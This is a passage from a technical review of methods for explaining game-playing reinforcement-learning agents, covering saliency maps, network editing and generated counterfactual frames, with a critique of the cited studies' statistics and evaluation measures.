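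The copies are not exact, because the original source code is not available. To check them, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, trained 30 agents per game in each version, ten with each of three algorithms. They judged the agents' scores and rankings similar enough in Breakout and Amidar. They couldn't compare scores in Space Invaders, because Toybox includes only the game's first level.

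Atrey and colleagues trained agents for Breakout and Amidar with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which learns a policy and a state value together. They used default settings and 40 million training iterations, then made gradient, blur and object saliency maps of the same edited states.

In Breakout, the agent's saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways by different numbers of pixels. The saliency on the tunnel got weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle also moved to the far left, but the original pattern still didn't return. Mirroring the scene also did not mirror the map. They conclude that the saliency depends heavily on the tunnel's position, not just on its presence. Their evidence consists of pictures and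 curves, without a statistical test.

**The Amidar score.** Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to tell how far it had got along a memorised route, which could work because Amidar is deterministic. Atrey and colleagues edited the score in four ways:

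- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and subtracted between 1 and 20 at every time step.

Atrey and colleagues tracked the first 1,000 time steps, averaging over 50 runs. Every edit changed the total reward, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its values in the unedited game. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.041 and 0.274. They conclude that saliency alone does not determine behaviour, since similar maps occurred with different rewards.

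**The Amidar enemies.** Enemies near the player seemed to be brighter on the map, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of one game and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They report no correlation on the object maps. They then moved salient enemies nearer or farther away at each time step. For all five enemies the effect on saliency was close to zero, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.97. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually count anything below 0.05 as significant.)

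### Was the map wrong, or the reading of it?

The Breakout experiment relies on the assumption that the agent treats all tunnels alike. If the agent had learned to make a tunnel in only one place, an accurate saliency map would be bright on that tunnel and dim on the others, which is roughly what Atrey and colleagues found.

Foley and colleagues tested whether agents understood tunnelling by watching them play, without using saliency maps. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, which left a tunnel one brick short of completion, and counted the time steps until the agent hit the last brick. An agent that understood tunnels should have done this quickly anywhere on the board. Instead, the median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps depending on the brick. An agent with 10 million steps of training preferred to send the ball to the right side, and one with 50 million preferred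 the centre column, whatever the board looked like. Foley and colleagues conclude that their agents had no general tunnelling strategy and were "only good at making one specific tunnel".

They trained these agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a relative of A2C, so this is only indirect evidence about the agent on the maps. A direct test would let that agent play on from the shifted board. If it kept aiming at the moved tunnel while the saliency faded, the map failed to show something the agent was using. If it sent the ball to the old spot, the map was right and only the word "tunnel" was too general. Atrey and colleagues don't report this comparison. They take the uneven saliency as evidence that the agent hasn't learned to aim at every possible tunnel, but that inference only works if the map is at least roughly faithful. The case is therefore evidence that people misinterpreted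 the map, but hardly any evidence that the map itself was wrong.

In Amidar, similarly, the saliency map highlighted the score, and the agent played worse when Atrey and colleagues changed it, as we should expect if the agent depends on the score. Their warning that correlation doesn't imply causation fits this case badly, because their experiment found that the score had a causal effect on play. The map didn't show how the agent used the score.

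Nor is it surprising that the saliency stayed the same under different edits, since the score can matter equally whichever number it shows.

Independent evidence suggests that the explanation about enemies was false. In Toybox's Amidar, enemies move in fixed loops. Tosch and colleagues tested an A2C agent trained against these enemies by starting them close to the player and changing how they moved, for instance by letting them turn at random or chase the player. The agent did surprisingly well at first, but only because it used up its jumps, which let the player get past enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly unless the enemies kept to their familiar loops. Tosch and colleagues suggest that the agent had memorised the enemies' paths and had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies. If the agent in the saliency maps had also memorised these paths, its distance from an enemy wouldn't matter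 much to it, and a map showing no effect of distance would be accurate.

In other games too, an agent's play can test a claim based on saliency maps. Greydanus and colleagues suggested that their Space Invaders agent watched the area above its ship partly to tell whether it was protected from enemy fire. Tosch and colleagues removed two of the three shields, and then all of them, and their agent didn't change where it preferred to stand. They warn that their version of the game is a poor test, since even random actions score fairly well in it.

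### The statistics

The Amidar results are less clear-cut than the text of the paper suggests. Atrey and colleagues write that the correlations for the score were insignificant for all but one of the four edits. Their own table has three significant ones, with p-values of 0.00015 or less. It also has two significant correlations between enemy distance and object saliency, where the text finds none. Here are the correlations for the unedited game, with the other two kinds of map from the appendix. A negative number means that an enemy was more salient when it was nearer:

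| Enemy | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.204 | −0.055 |
| 2 | −0.298 | −0.191 | −0.145 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.283 | −0.113 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.320 | −0.087 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.217 | −0.076 |

For the object maps, the correlations for enemies 3 and 4 are significant but have opposite signs. The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because its p-value is 0.35, and a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would have a p-value far below 0.001. All ten correlations for the blur and gradient maps are negative, and nine are significant. So the impression that nearby enemies are brighter was correct for two of the three kinds of map. The relation is weak, though, since even the strongest correlation, −0.320, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in saliency.

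The significant results are also weaker evidence than they appear. The p-values for both the score and the unedited enemies are consistent with a calculation that treats 1,000 time steps as independent observations. Successive moments of a game are much alike, so they provide less evidence than that calculation assumes. In the score experiment, Atrey and colleagues also set the saliency to zero and froze the reward once an agent had died. Early deaths therefore move both quantities away from their values in the unedited game at the same time, which could by itself produce some correlation.

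Moving the enemies is the better test of cause and effect, but most of the samples were small. The published correlations and p-values imply only about 110 to 150 observations for four of the five enemies, and a test with that many observations would usually fail to detect a true correlation of 0.1. On the blur maps, the one enemy with a larger sample showed an effect in the expected direction ($r=-0.126$, $p=0.01$).

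Together, the tables suggest that nearby enemies were slightly more salient in ordinary play and that most of this relation disappeared when the experimenters moved the enemies themselves. This would support the argument better than finding no correlation, because an observer would have seen a real pattern and still have been wrong about its cause.

### How far the argument reaches

The experiments cover two games and one training algorithm with default settings. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary because they are studying methods of explanation, not these particular agents. The choice could still affect the results, because agents trained with other algorithms rely on different things. Beylier and colleagues compared four algorithms on four Atari games and found that, in every game, agents trained with the same algorithm had significantly more similar relevance profiles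 than agents trained with different ones.

How much this matters depends on which conclusion we draw from the paper. The weaker one is that a saliency map alone can't reliably establish an explanation of behaviour. That mostly follows from the causal graph, since different representations can produce the same map, and a few examples are enough to show that the problem is real. The stronger one is that saliency maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between semantic concepts and agent behavior". To support that, we need some idea of how often they fail to do so, and three case studies aren't enough to estimate it, particularly when the maps may have been accurate in all three. The title, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, fits the weaker conclusion.

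Saulières counts 32 works on saliency maps for agents but still refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of how people use them. People who want to keep using saliency maps have mostly not disputed the weaker conclusion, that the maps suggest explanations but do not establish them. They have tried to add the evidence needed to establish those explanations.

### Editing the network

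One way to do so is to change the network rather than the game. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player must avoid buzzsaws and moving enemies and collect a coin at the end of the level. The game generates each level at random, so the agent can't rely on a memorised route. Its network outputs a policy and a state value. Because the coin is the only reward, the value effectively estimates the chance of finishing the level, with later success counting for less.

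Hilton and colleagues divided the agent's estimated chance of success among the activations of a hidden layer, using a method that adds up the gradient as the activations rise from zero to their actual levels. They then grouped the layer's channels into a few directions, some of which responded to recognisable things such as buzzsaws, coins or enemies moving left. The resulting map shows which objects raise or lower that estimate.

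To test whether the agent used the buzzsaw direction $v$, they removed it from the activations with the projection matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the activations by $P$ deletes their component along $v$ and keeps everything at right angles to it. Hilton and colleagues built this multiplication into the weights of the next layer, so the rest of the network could no longer receive the buzzsaw signal from that direction. They did the same for enemies moving left, and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause:

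| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

This is much better evidence than anything in the survey. Removing the buzzsaw direction made the agent run into buzzsaws about 34 times as often and left its other abilities intact. In the template's terms, Hilton and colleagues changed the representation $R$ itself, which no edit to the game can do, and measured the effect on the behaviour $B$.

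In the last row, where the buzzsaws were invisible, the agent failed on 32.20% of levels, so the edit did only about 39% as much damage as hiding the buzzsaws completely. Hilton and colleagues repeated the procedure but never got beyond roughly 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that didn't appear in their map as a buzzsaw feature.

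Hilton and colleagues also describe two "hallucinations". In one, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. This resembles the claim that the Seaquest agent supposedly misunderstood the diver, but it's a better claim because they identify a direction in the network that responds to coins and say it was active where there was no coin. Someone could check that, or remove the direction and see whether the jump disappears, though they don't report doing so.

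Even a correct attribution to the coin doesn't show whether the agent is heading for the coin or just for the end of the level, because the coin is always at the end. Certain long walls are always at the end too, and Hilton and colleagues point out that a network could raise its estimate by 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or raise it by 3% for the coin and lower it by 1% for the wall, with much the same effect. Finding out would require moving the coin, which is an edit to the game state of the kind Atrey and colleagues recommend.

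It is also unclear whether the method would work on Amidar or Breakout. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, two researchers judged on average 20% of the features interpretable, compared with 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels, though the paper admits that the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Hilton and colleagues suspect that interpretable features tend to arise only when training is varied enough, but call this "highly unproven". If they are right, a deterministic game with few layouts is unlikely to produce such features.

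### Following saliency through training

Beylier and colleagues stay closer to ordinary saliency maps. In a paper that first appeared in November 2025, they test their relevance profiles against the agents' behaviour, citing as one reason the survey's finding that 7% of claims had experimental support.

Their clearest result is from Breakout, where they trained ten agents with each of A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns. Early in training, before their play noticeably improved, all four kinds of agent shifted relevance from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle. They later diverged, and by the end the DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with only about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents.

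If the profiles mean anything, a change to the bricks should hurt the first pair of algorithms more. Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and computed the relative change in average score:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent scores nothing. The values for DQN and QR-DQN agents fell close to −1 during training, while those for A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

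DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer, a store of past moves reused many times, so rare arrangements of bricks can have a large influence. To look for the reason, Beylier and colleagues varied the buffer's size from 100 to 1,000,000 moves. With large buffers, the share of relevance on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. Each setting had only three agents, and the effect on QR-DQN was weaker.

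This answers part of the objection, since the profile led to a prediction that could have failed, and the prediction held for agents from four algorithms with a sensible control. However, recolouring is a distortion in Atrey and colleagues' terms, because it changes the pixels without changing the game state. It shows that DQN agents depend on how the bricks look, but not whether they recognise tunnels, prefer certain columns or are simply confused by unfamiliar colours. The profile also has no entry for a tunnel, because a tunnel is an arrangement of missing bricks and the method assigns relevance to objects labelled in advance. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that such labels can obscure relations between objects, such as distances.

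A second experiment comes closer to testing what goal an agent pursues. Beylier and colleagues built two versions of Pong with a second ball, which earned the agent a point when hit in one version and nothing in the other. They then gave 20 trained agents per version 100 trials each in which an agent could reach one ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with more relevance, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. When the second ball brought no reward, agents still gave it some relevance and sometimes went for it. Here the profile matched the agents' choices, but the reward shaped both, so the match doesn't prove that a ball's relevance reflects what drives the choice.

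The profiles also have artefacts. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, it received more relevance from networks that had not yet learned anything. In another task, a simulated arm had to press the correct one of four buttons. Agents whose buttons moved during training had significantly more relevance on the buttons than agents whose buttons stayed in place ($p=0.009$, ten agents per group). Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the test was inconclusive.

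Neither group shows that a saliency map can explain an agent without an experiment. In both studies, the researchers used saliency maps to decide where to intervene, then used the interventions to separate good explanations from bad ones, as Atrey and colleagues proposed.

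## Generating a game frame in which the agent would act differently

Atrey and colleagues edited their games by hand to test a specific hypothesis each time, but a neural network can generate the edit instead. Someone picks a frame and an action that the agent didn't take, and the network generates a similar frame meant to make the agent take that action. Olson, Neal and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) and expanded it in their 2021 paper. They intended it for people who must decide whether an agent is fit for use. The user watches a replay, stops it at a key moment and asks for a counterfactual frame.

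Simpler methods did badly at generating such frames. Olson and colleagues tried the Contrastive Explanation Method, which looks for absent features that would change a network's output if added. It returned either the original frame or one covered in "snow". Other methods for image classifiers replace regions of a picture or fill them in with plausible pixels, but Olson and colleagues argue that such edits easily break the rules of an Atari game.

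### Separating the action from the rest of the frame

Olson and colleagues began by splitting the trained agent in two. The first part, $A$, turns the input $s$ into a list of 256 numbers, $z = A(s)$, which are the values of the agent's last layer before the output. The second, $\pi$, turns $z$ into a probability for each action. The researchers then let the agent play for 40 million steps, with some random actions for variety, and trained four more networks on the recorded frames.

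An encoder $E$ compresses each frame to 16 numbers, and a generator $G$ redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Their loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the squared error of the redrawn frame, averaged over the recorded data $\mathcal{X}$:

$$L_{AE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{s} \lVert G(E(s), \pi(A(s))) - s \rVert_2^2$$

With this loss alone, the generator could ignore the action probabilities and rely on the 16 numbers. Changing the probabilities would then leave the frame as it was. So a third network, the discriminator $D$, learns to predict the action probabilities from $E(s)$, while the encoder learns to make that impossible:

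$$L_D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{s} \lVert D(E(s)) - \pi(A(s)) \rVert_2^2, \qquad L_{Adv} = \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{s} -H(D(E(s)))$$

$H$ is entropy, which is highest when the discriminator gives every action the same probability. Training removes information about the action from $E(s)$, so the generator has to get it from $\pi$. If the weight $\lambda$ is too large, the encoder loses too much information and the frames look unrealistic. If it is too small, changing the action probabilities barely changes the frame. Olson and colleagues used $\lambda = 20$.

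In the toy game, an encoder of this kind might keep only whether the alien is to the left or the right, because the agent's score depends on the distance and not the side. The generator would then have to recover the distance and the bullet from the action probabilities, which it could do because the six states with the alien on the right have six different scores. If it received only the action "dodge" instead of the probabilities, the squared error would push it towards the average of the five dodging states on that side, with the alien 2.2 columns away and 0.6 of a bullet.

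To produce a frame for another action $a'$, the generator needs new action probabilities as input. Setting the probability of $a'$ to 100% doesn't work well. If we treat the toy agent's score as the logit for shooting and give dodging a logit of 0, the probability of dodging never exceeds 98%. A generator trained on that agent's play would never have received 100% as an input, so its output would be unpredictable.

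Olson and colleagues therefore look for an internal state that the agent might really have. Their fourth network, a Wasserstein auto-encoder, compresses $z$ to a code of 128 numbers with an encoder $E_W$ and restores it with a decoder $D_W$:

$$L_{WAE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{s} \lVert D_W(E_W(z)) - z \rVert_2^2 + \text{MMD}$$

The last term, maximum mean discrepancy, is a penalty on the distribution of the codes. It is there to keep them compact and free of "holes", regions whose codes decode into nothing realistic. The search is for the nearest code at which the agent's output layer prefers $a'$:

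$$\min_{z_w^*} \lVert E_W(A(s)) - z_w^* \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a \pi(D_W(z_w^*), a) = a'$$

In practice, Olson and colleagues replace the constraint with a term that falls as $a'$ becomes more probable, and follow the gradient downhill:

$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w} \lVert z_w - E_W(A(s)) \rVert_2^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_W(z_w), a')\bigr)$$

They decode the result and compute its action probabilities. The generator takes these probabilities and the original $E(s)$ and outputs the counterfactual frame $s'$.

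The weak point is the last step, because the agent may not choose $a'$ when given the generated frame $s'$. The search changes the agent's internal state until the output layer selects $a'$, but no loss measures what the agent does with $s'$ as input. Passing $s'$ through the whole agent may produce a different internal state and a different action.

### How real the frames look

Many of the published examples make sense. In Crazy Climber, where the player scales a building, the agent climbs once the enemy above it is gone. In Seaquest, the agent turns its submarine around and fires once a new enemy appears on the left. Olson and colleagues conclude from this frame that the agent understands where enemies appear and which way its submarine faces. One frame can't support that conclusion, and Atrey and colleagues found the same kind of inference, from an image to a strategy, in the literature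 on saliency maps. Another Seaquest frame makes less sense because it contains two submarines, and the player has only one.

Thirty people without machine learning expertise rated the realism of frames on a scale up to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97 and generated frames 4.00. Frames from a cut-down version, whose generator redraws the picture directly from $z$ without the other three networks, averaged 1.93. The extra networks closed about two thirds of the gap between the cut-down version and the real game. The ratings measure only how a frame looks. A realistic frame can still show a situation the game doesn't allow, and even a perfect frame may not change the agent's action.

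Olson and colleagues relied on human judgement because they distrusted numerical measures of counterfactuals. For example, they said that the probability that the agent takes $a'$ in the generated frame may measure the wrong thing. Later work uses a closely related measure as its main result.

### Actions as image domains

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, leave the agent's internal layers alone. Their starting point is image translation, in which a network turns a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while keeping the background. They treat each action as a kind of picture. All the frames in which a Pac-Man agent goes left form one domain, and all those in which it goes right form another:

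$$A_i = \{\, s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i \,\}$$

Explaining why the agent went left and not right then means translating the frame from the "left" domain to the "right" one.

They use StarGAN, an existing network that translates between many domains with a single generator $G(s,a')$. As in any generative adversarial network, or GAN, a discriminator learns to tell real pictures from generated ones while the generator learns to defeat it. StarGAN's discriminator has two outputs: $D_{src}$ scores how real a frame looks, and $D_{cls}$ guesses which action the agent takes in it. Training combines three losses:

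$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_s[D_{src}(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[D_{src}(G(s,a'))] - \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\bigl[(\lVert \nabla_{\hat s} D_{src}(\hat s)\rVert_2 - 1)^2\bigr]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls}^{a} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}[-\log D_{cls}(a \mid s)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{cls}^{a'} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,a'}\bigl[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1\bigr]$$

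The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the gap between the realism scores of real and generated frames, which the discriminator learns to widen and the generator to narrow. Its last term keeps the discriminator's slope close to 1 so that training stays stable. The classification loss teaches $D_{cls}$ the agent's choices on real frames, and teaches the generator to draw frames that $D_{cls}$ assigns to the target action. The reconstruction loss requires that translating a frame to $a'$ and back to $a$ returns the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The full objectives are

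$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\mathcal{L}_{cls}^{a}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\mathcal{L}_{cls}^{a'} + \lambda_{rec}\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

with $\lambda_{cls}=1$, $\lambda_{rec}=10$ and $\lambda_{gp}=10$.

None of these formulas includes the agent. The method uses the agent only to label the recorded frames with actions, so it works with any agent. But the generator learns from $D_{cls}$, which imitates the agent and is in effect a surrogate model. Wherever $D_{cls}$ mispredicts the agent's action, the generator learns the wrong edit.

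There is no ready-made set of labelled images, so the quality of the recordings matters a lot. Successive frames are nearly identical, and a trained agent tends to repeat the same few routes and use some actions far more than others. Huber and colleagues made the agent act at random 20% of the time to reach more varied situations, then discarded the frames with random actions. For the Pac-Man agents, they also removed duplicates and discarded frames with common actions until every action was equally frequent. Of 400,000 recorded states per agent, this left 230,450 for one that played for the usual points, 277,045 for one rewarded only for eating power pills, and 40,580 for one rewarded for staying alive. In a test on the first of these agents, skipping the cleaning lowered the share of generated frames that produced the intended action from 59% to 45%.

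### Validity, proximity and sparsity

That share is the validity, the first of three standard measures. If $N_T$ of $N$ generated frames make the agent take the intended action, then

$$\text{validity} = \frac{N_T}{N}$$

$$\text{proximity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s'\rVert_1}{255\,S}, \qquad \text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s'\rVert_0}{S}$$

Here $S$ is the number of colour values in the frame, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. Proximity falls as the total size of the changes grows, and sparsity falls as more values change, however slightly. All three measures are best at 1. They have to be read together because a method that returned the original frame unchanged would score 1 for both proximity and sparsity.

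Huber and colleagues compared their method with Olson and colleagues' method on three Ms. Pac-Man agents and two Space Invaders agents. One of the Space Invaders agents, which Olson and colleagues had trained, is flawed because it receives frames without the player's laser cannon.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson's method | Sparsity, GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity, Olson's method |
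|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, usual points | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, survival | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The Ms. Pac-Man agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so picking actions at random would have given a validity of 0.20 and 0.17. Olson's method did about as well as chance in four of the five cases. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the lack, described above, of a loss that ties the generated frame to the agent's action. Their own method does well above chance but still fails on 30% to 54% of frames. Anyone who uses it should first run the agent on each generated frame and discard the failures.

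Proximity was between 0.995 and 0.998 for GANterfactual-RL and between 0.992 and 0.995 for Olson's method. The values are close because most of each Atari frame stays the same. For the first agent in the table, the values are 0.997 and 0.992, so Olson's method changed the frame by nearly three times as much.

The way Huber and colleagues measured validity also has a problem. The agents take four frames as input, but the generator draws only one because it is meant for people to look at. Huber and colleagues therefore gave the agent four copies of the generated frame. Nothing moves in such a stack, so it doesn't show which way a ghost or a laser is going. The agent's action might change because of the edit or because the scene has frozen, and an edit that would have worked with normal motion might fail. Stacking four copies of the *original* frame and counting how often the agent changes its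 action would separate the two effects, but the published results contain no such control.

The flawed agent provides a better check because we know what it can't respond to. In the example frames, both methods leave the laser cannon in place for the flawed agent and sometimes move it for the normal one. Olson's method does this even though the agent chooses the intended action on its frames no more often than chance. Huber and colleagues suggest that removing the action from $E(s)$ is good at separating objects that matter to the agent from those that don't, even if the generator then gets the details of the edit wrong. If so, the frames can show which objects an agent ignores, but not how an object would have to change for the agent to act differently.

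### Using a saliency map to limit the edit

*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) generates all four grey frames, plus a colour version of the latest one for people to view. It points out that training on single frames also gives the discriminator bad labels, because two situations can have the same latest frame while the agent acts differently in them because objects were moving differently.

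Their other change is to tell the generator where to make its edits. They compute a saliency map $m$ for each input with Eigen-CAM, a method based on the main patterns in the network's activations. The generator receives the frames, the map and the target action, and produces new frames $s'$ and a prediction $m'$ of what their saliency map will be. Besides an adversarial and a reconstruction loss much like those of GANterfactual-RL, it has three more:

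$$\mathcal{L}^{cls} = \mathbb{E}[-\log \pi(a' \mid s')]$$

$$\mathcal{L}^{fuse} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert (s-s') \odot (1-m)\rVert_1\bigr], \qquad \mathcal{L}^{pred} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert m' - M(s')\rVert_1\bigr]$$

The loss term $\mathcal{L}^{cls}$ uses the agent's own output $\pi$, whereas Huber and colleagues use the discriminator's guess. $\mathcal{L}^{fuse}$ penalises changes outside the salient areas, and $\mathcal{L}^{pred}$ compares the predicted map with the real map $M(s')$ of the new frames.

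Samadi and colleagues tested agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C in two simple driving simulators and three Atari games. The table gives the lowest and highest validity across the three agents, in percent:

| Environment | SAFE-RL | GANterfactual-RL | Olson's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 99–100 | 74–78 | 81–100 |
| Roundabout | 60–100 | 28–82 | training failed |
| Pong | 94–100 | 66–85 | 71–96 |
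| Space Invaders | 46–57 | 30–35 | 71–100 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 39–43 | 25–41 | 76–100 |

SAFE-RL beats GANterfactual-RL for all 15 combinations of agent and environment. But its results for Olson's method in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man completely contradict the earlier comparison. Samadi and colleagues trained different agents and searched over several network sizes for Olson's method, whereas Huber and colleagues mostly kept its published settings. Samadi and colleagues attribute the method's high scores to overfitting, saying that the generator changed the agent's action in nearly every case by drawing the same scenes repeatedly. In Ms. Pac-Man, its frames differed from the originals in 90% to 93% of pixels.

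Olson and colleagues were right to be suspicious of measures like validity. For the toy agent, a program that always returned "alien three columns away, bullet overhead" would have a validity of 100% for dodging, but would explain nothing about any particular shot. High validity counts in a method's favour only if the frames also stay close to the query state.

SAFE-RL stayed closer to the original frames, changing 14% to 20% of pixels in Space Invaders and 56% to 57% in Ms. Pac-Man. To find out why, Samadi and colleagues switched off the two saliency losses for the DQN agent on the highway. Validity was 77% with neither loss, 81% with $\mathcal{L}^{fuse}$ alone, 95% with $\mathcal{L}^{pred}$ alone and 100% with both. Adding $\mathcal{L}^{fuse}$ alone reduced the share of changed pixels from 78% to about 55%. All four versions were also trained against the real agent, so, surprisingly, that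 training doesn't seem to have been enough by itself.

Building a counterfactual method on a saliency map is less circular than it seems, because the finished frames are tested on the agent. But a misleading map can still keep the method from finding a correct counterfactual. $M(s)$ depends only on the input, not on the action to be explained, so it has the weakness of maps that show what affects the network in general. The map could also be dark where the absence of an object matters. If the toy agent's map were dark in the empty space overhead, $\mathcal{L}^{fuse}$ would penalize adding a bullet there. The penalty does not rule out such additions, and in the highway examples SAFE-RL often adds a vehicle to an empty lane. For instance, to make the DQN agent slow down instead of speeding up, it placed vehicles on all sides of the car. Samadi and colleagues take such frames as a sign that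 the agent's policy is rational, but four edits of one scene are weak evidence for that.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have replaced GANs as the usual way to generate realistic images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can produce a new one by starting from noise and removing it step by step. According to *FiRe* (2026), these models have become a major approach to generating counterfactuals for image classifiers. DiME, the first of these methods, uses the classifier's gradient to steer the noise removal so that the image gradually moves towards the target class. It is slow because the classifier needs a clean image at each step, and producing one takes a further round of noise removal.

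Researchers don't seem to have used diffusion methods to explain game-playing agents yet. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning as limited, and applied only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. That overlooks SAFE-RL's driving simulators, though these are simple too. One obstacle to using diffusion may be that Atari agents haven't been trained on noisy frames. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, criticise existing methods for depending on classifiers that work reliably on noisy images. They build the classifier into the diffusion model instead, but doing this for an existing agent would mean explaining a copy of it.

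The closest work with games, *Look Back* (2026), produces counterfactuals in Pearl's sense to train agents. It uses a diffusion model of Chrome's dinosaur game to generate what would have happened after a different action, with the same random events as in the recorded game. This shows the outcome of a different action, whereas explaining the agent's choice requires a situation in which the agent would act differently.

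Driving research already uses diffusion models to edit the inputs of trained systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a detector lists the objects in a camera image, a language model proposes one edit from a fixed list of types, and a diffusion editor carries it out. The pipeline then reruns the driving planner with every other input unchanged. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) removes pedestrians from real camera frames, confirms each removal with a detector, and compares six driving systems on the same edits. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that a driving model names as its reason and checks whether the planned path changes.

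These experiments start with a chosen edit and measure the agent's response, which may not change. Olson's method, GANterfactual-RL and SAFE-RL work in the opposite direction, starting with the desired response and searching for an edit that produces it. The search can turn up causes nobody thought of, but it can also turn up edits that work for no understandable reason.

### More than one nearest frame

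Even a perfect search may find several equally small changes that alter the agent's action. For the toy agent at $d=1$, $b=0$, moving the alien one column farther away and adding a bullet are each a change of one unit, and either makes the agent dodge. Someone who sees only the moved alien learns that the agent shoots at close range, but may not realize that it also responds to bullets.

Other measures of distance break the tie, but not all in the same way. Moving the alien lowers the agent's score by 1 and adding a bullet lowers it by 3, so a search in the agent's internal layer, like Olson's, would probably move the alien. A search for the smallest change in pixels would add the bullet, because a bullet may be only a few pixels, while moving the alien means erasing it in one place and drawing it in another. Neither measure is the right one, and the choice between them determines which half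 of the agent's rule the user sees.

In real games, a decision can also have more than one correct counterfactual. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* makes counterfactuals by deleting parts of the frame, and *Super Mario Bros* is one of its test cases. In one scene, the agent was jumping to the right at full speed. Deleting either an enemy or the top of a pipe made it simply jump. Either frame correctly answers "why did it accelerate?", but a reader needs both to learn that there were two obstacles.

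The generators of GANterfactual-RL and SAFE-RL return one frame for each target action, because their only inputs are the state, the target and, in SAFE-RL, the saliency map. Generating a frame for every other action, as Samadi and colleagues do for one highway scene, gives more variety, but it doesn't help with the toy agent, which has only one other action. It would be better to generate several frames for the same action and require them to differ.

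### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

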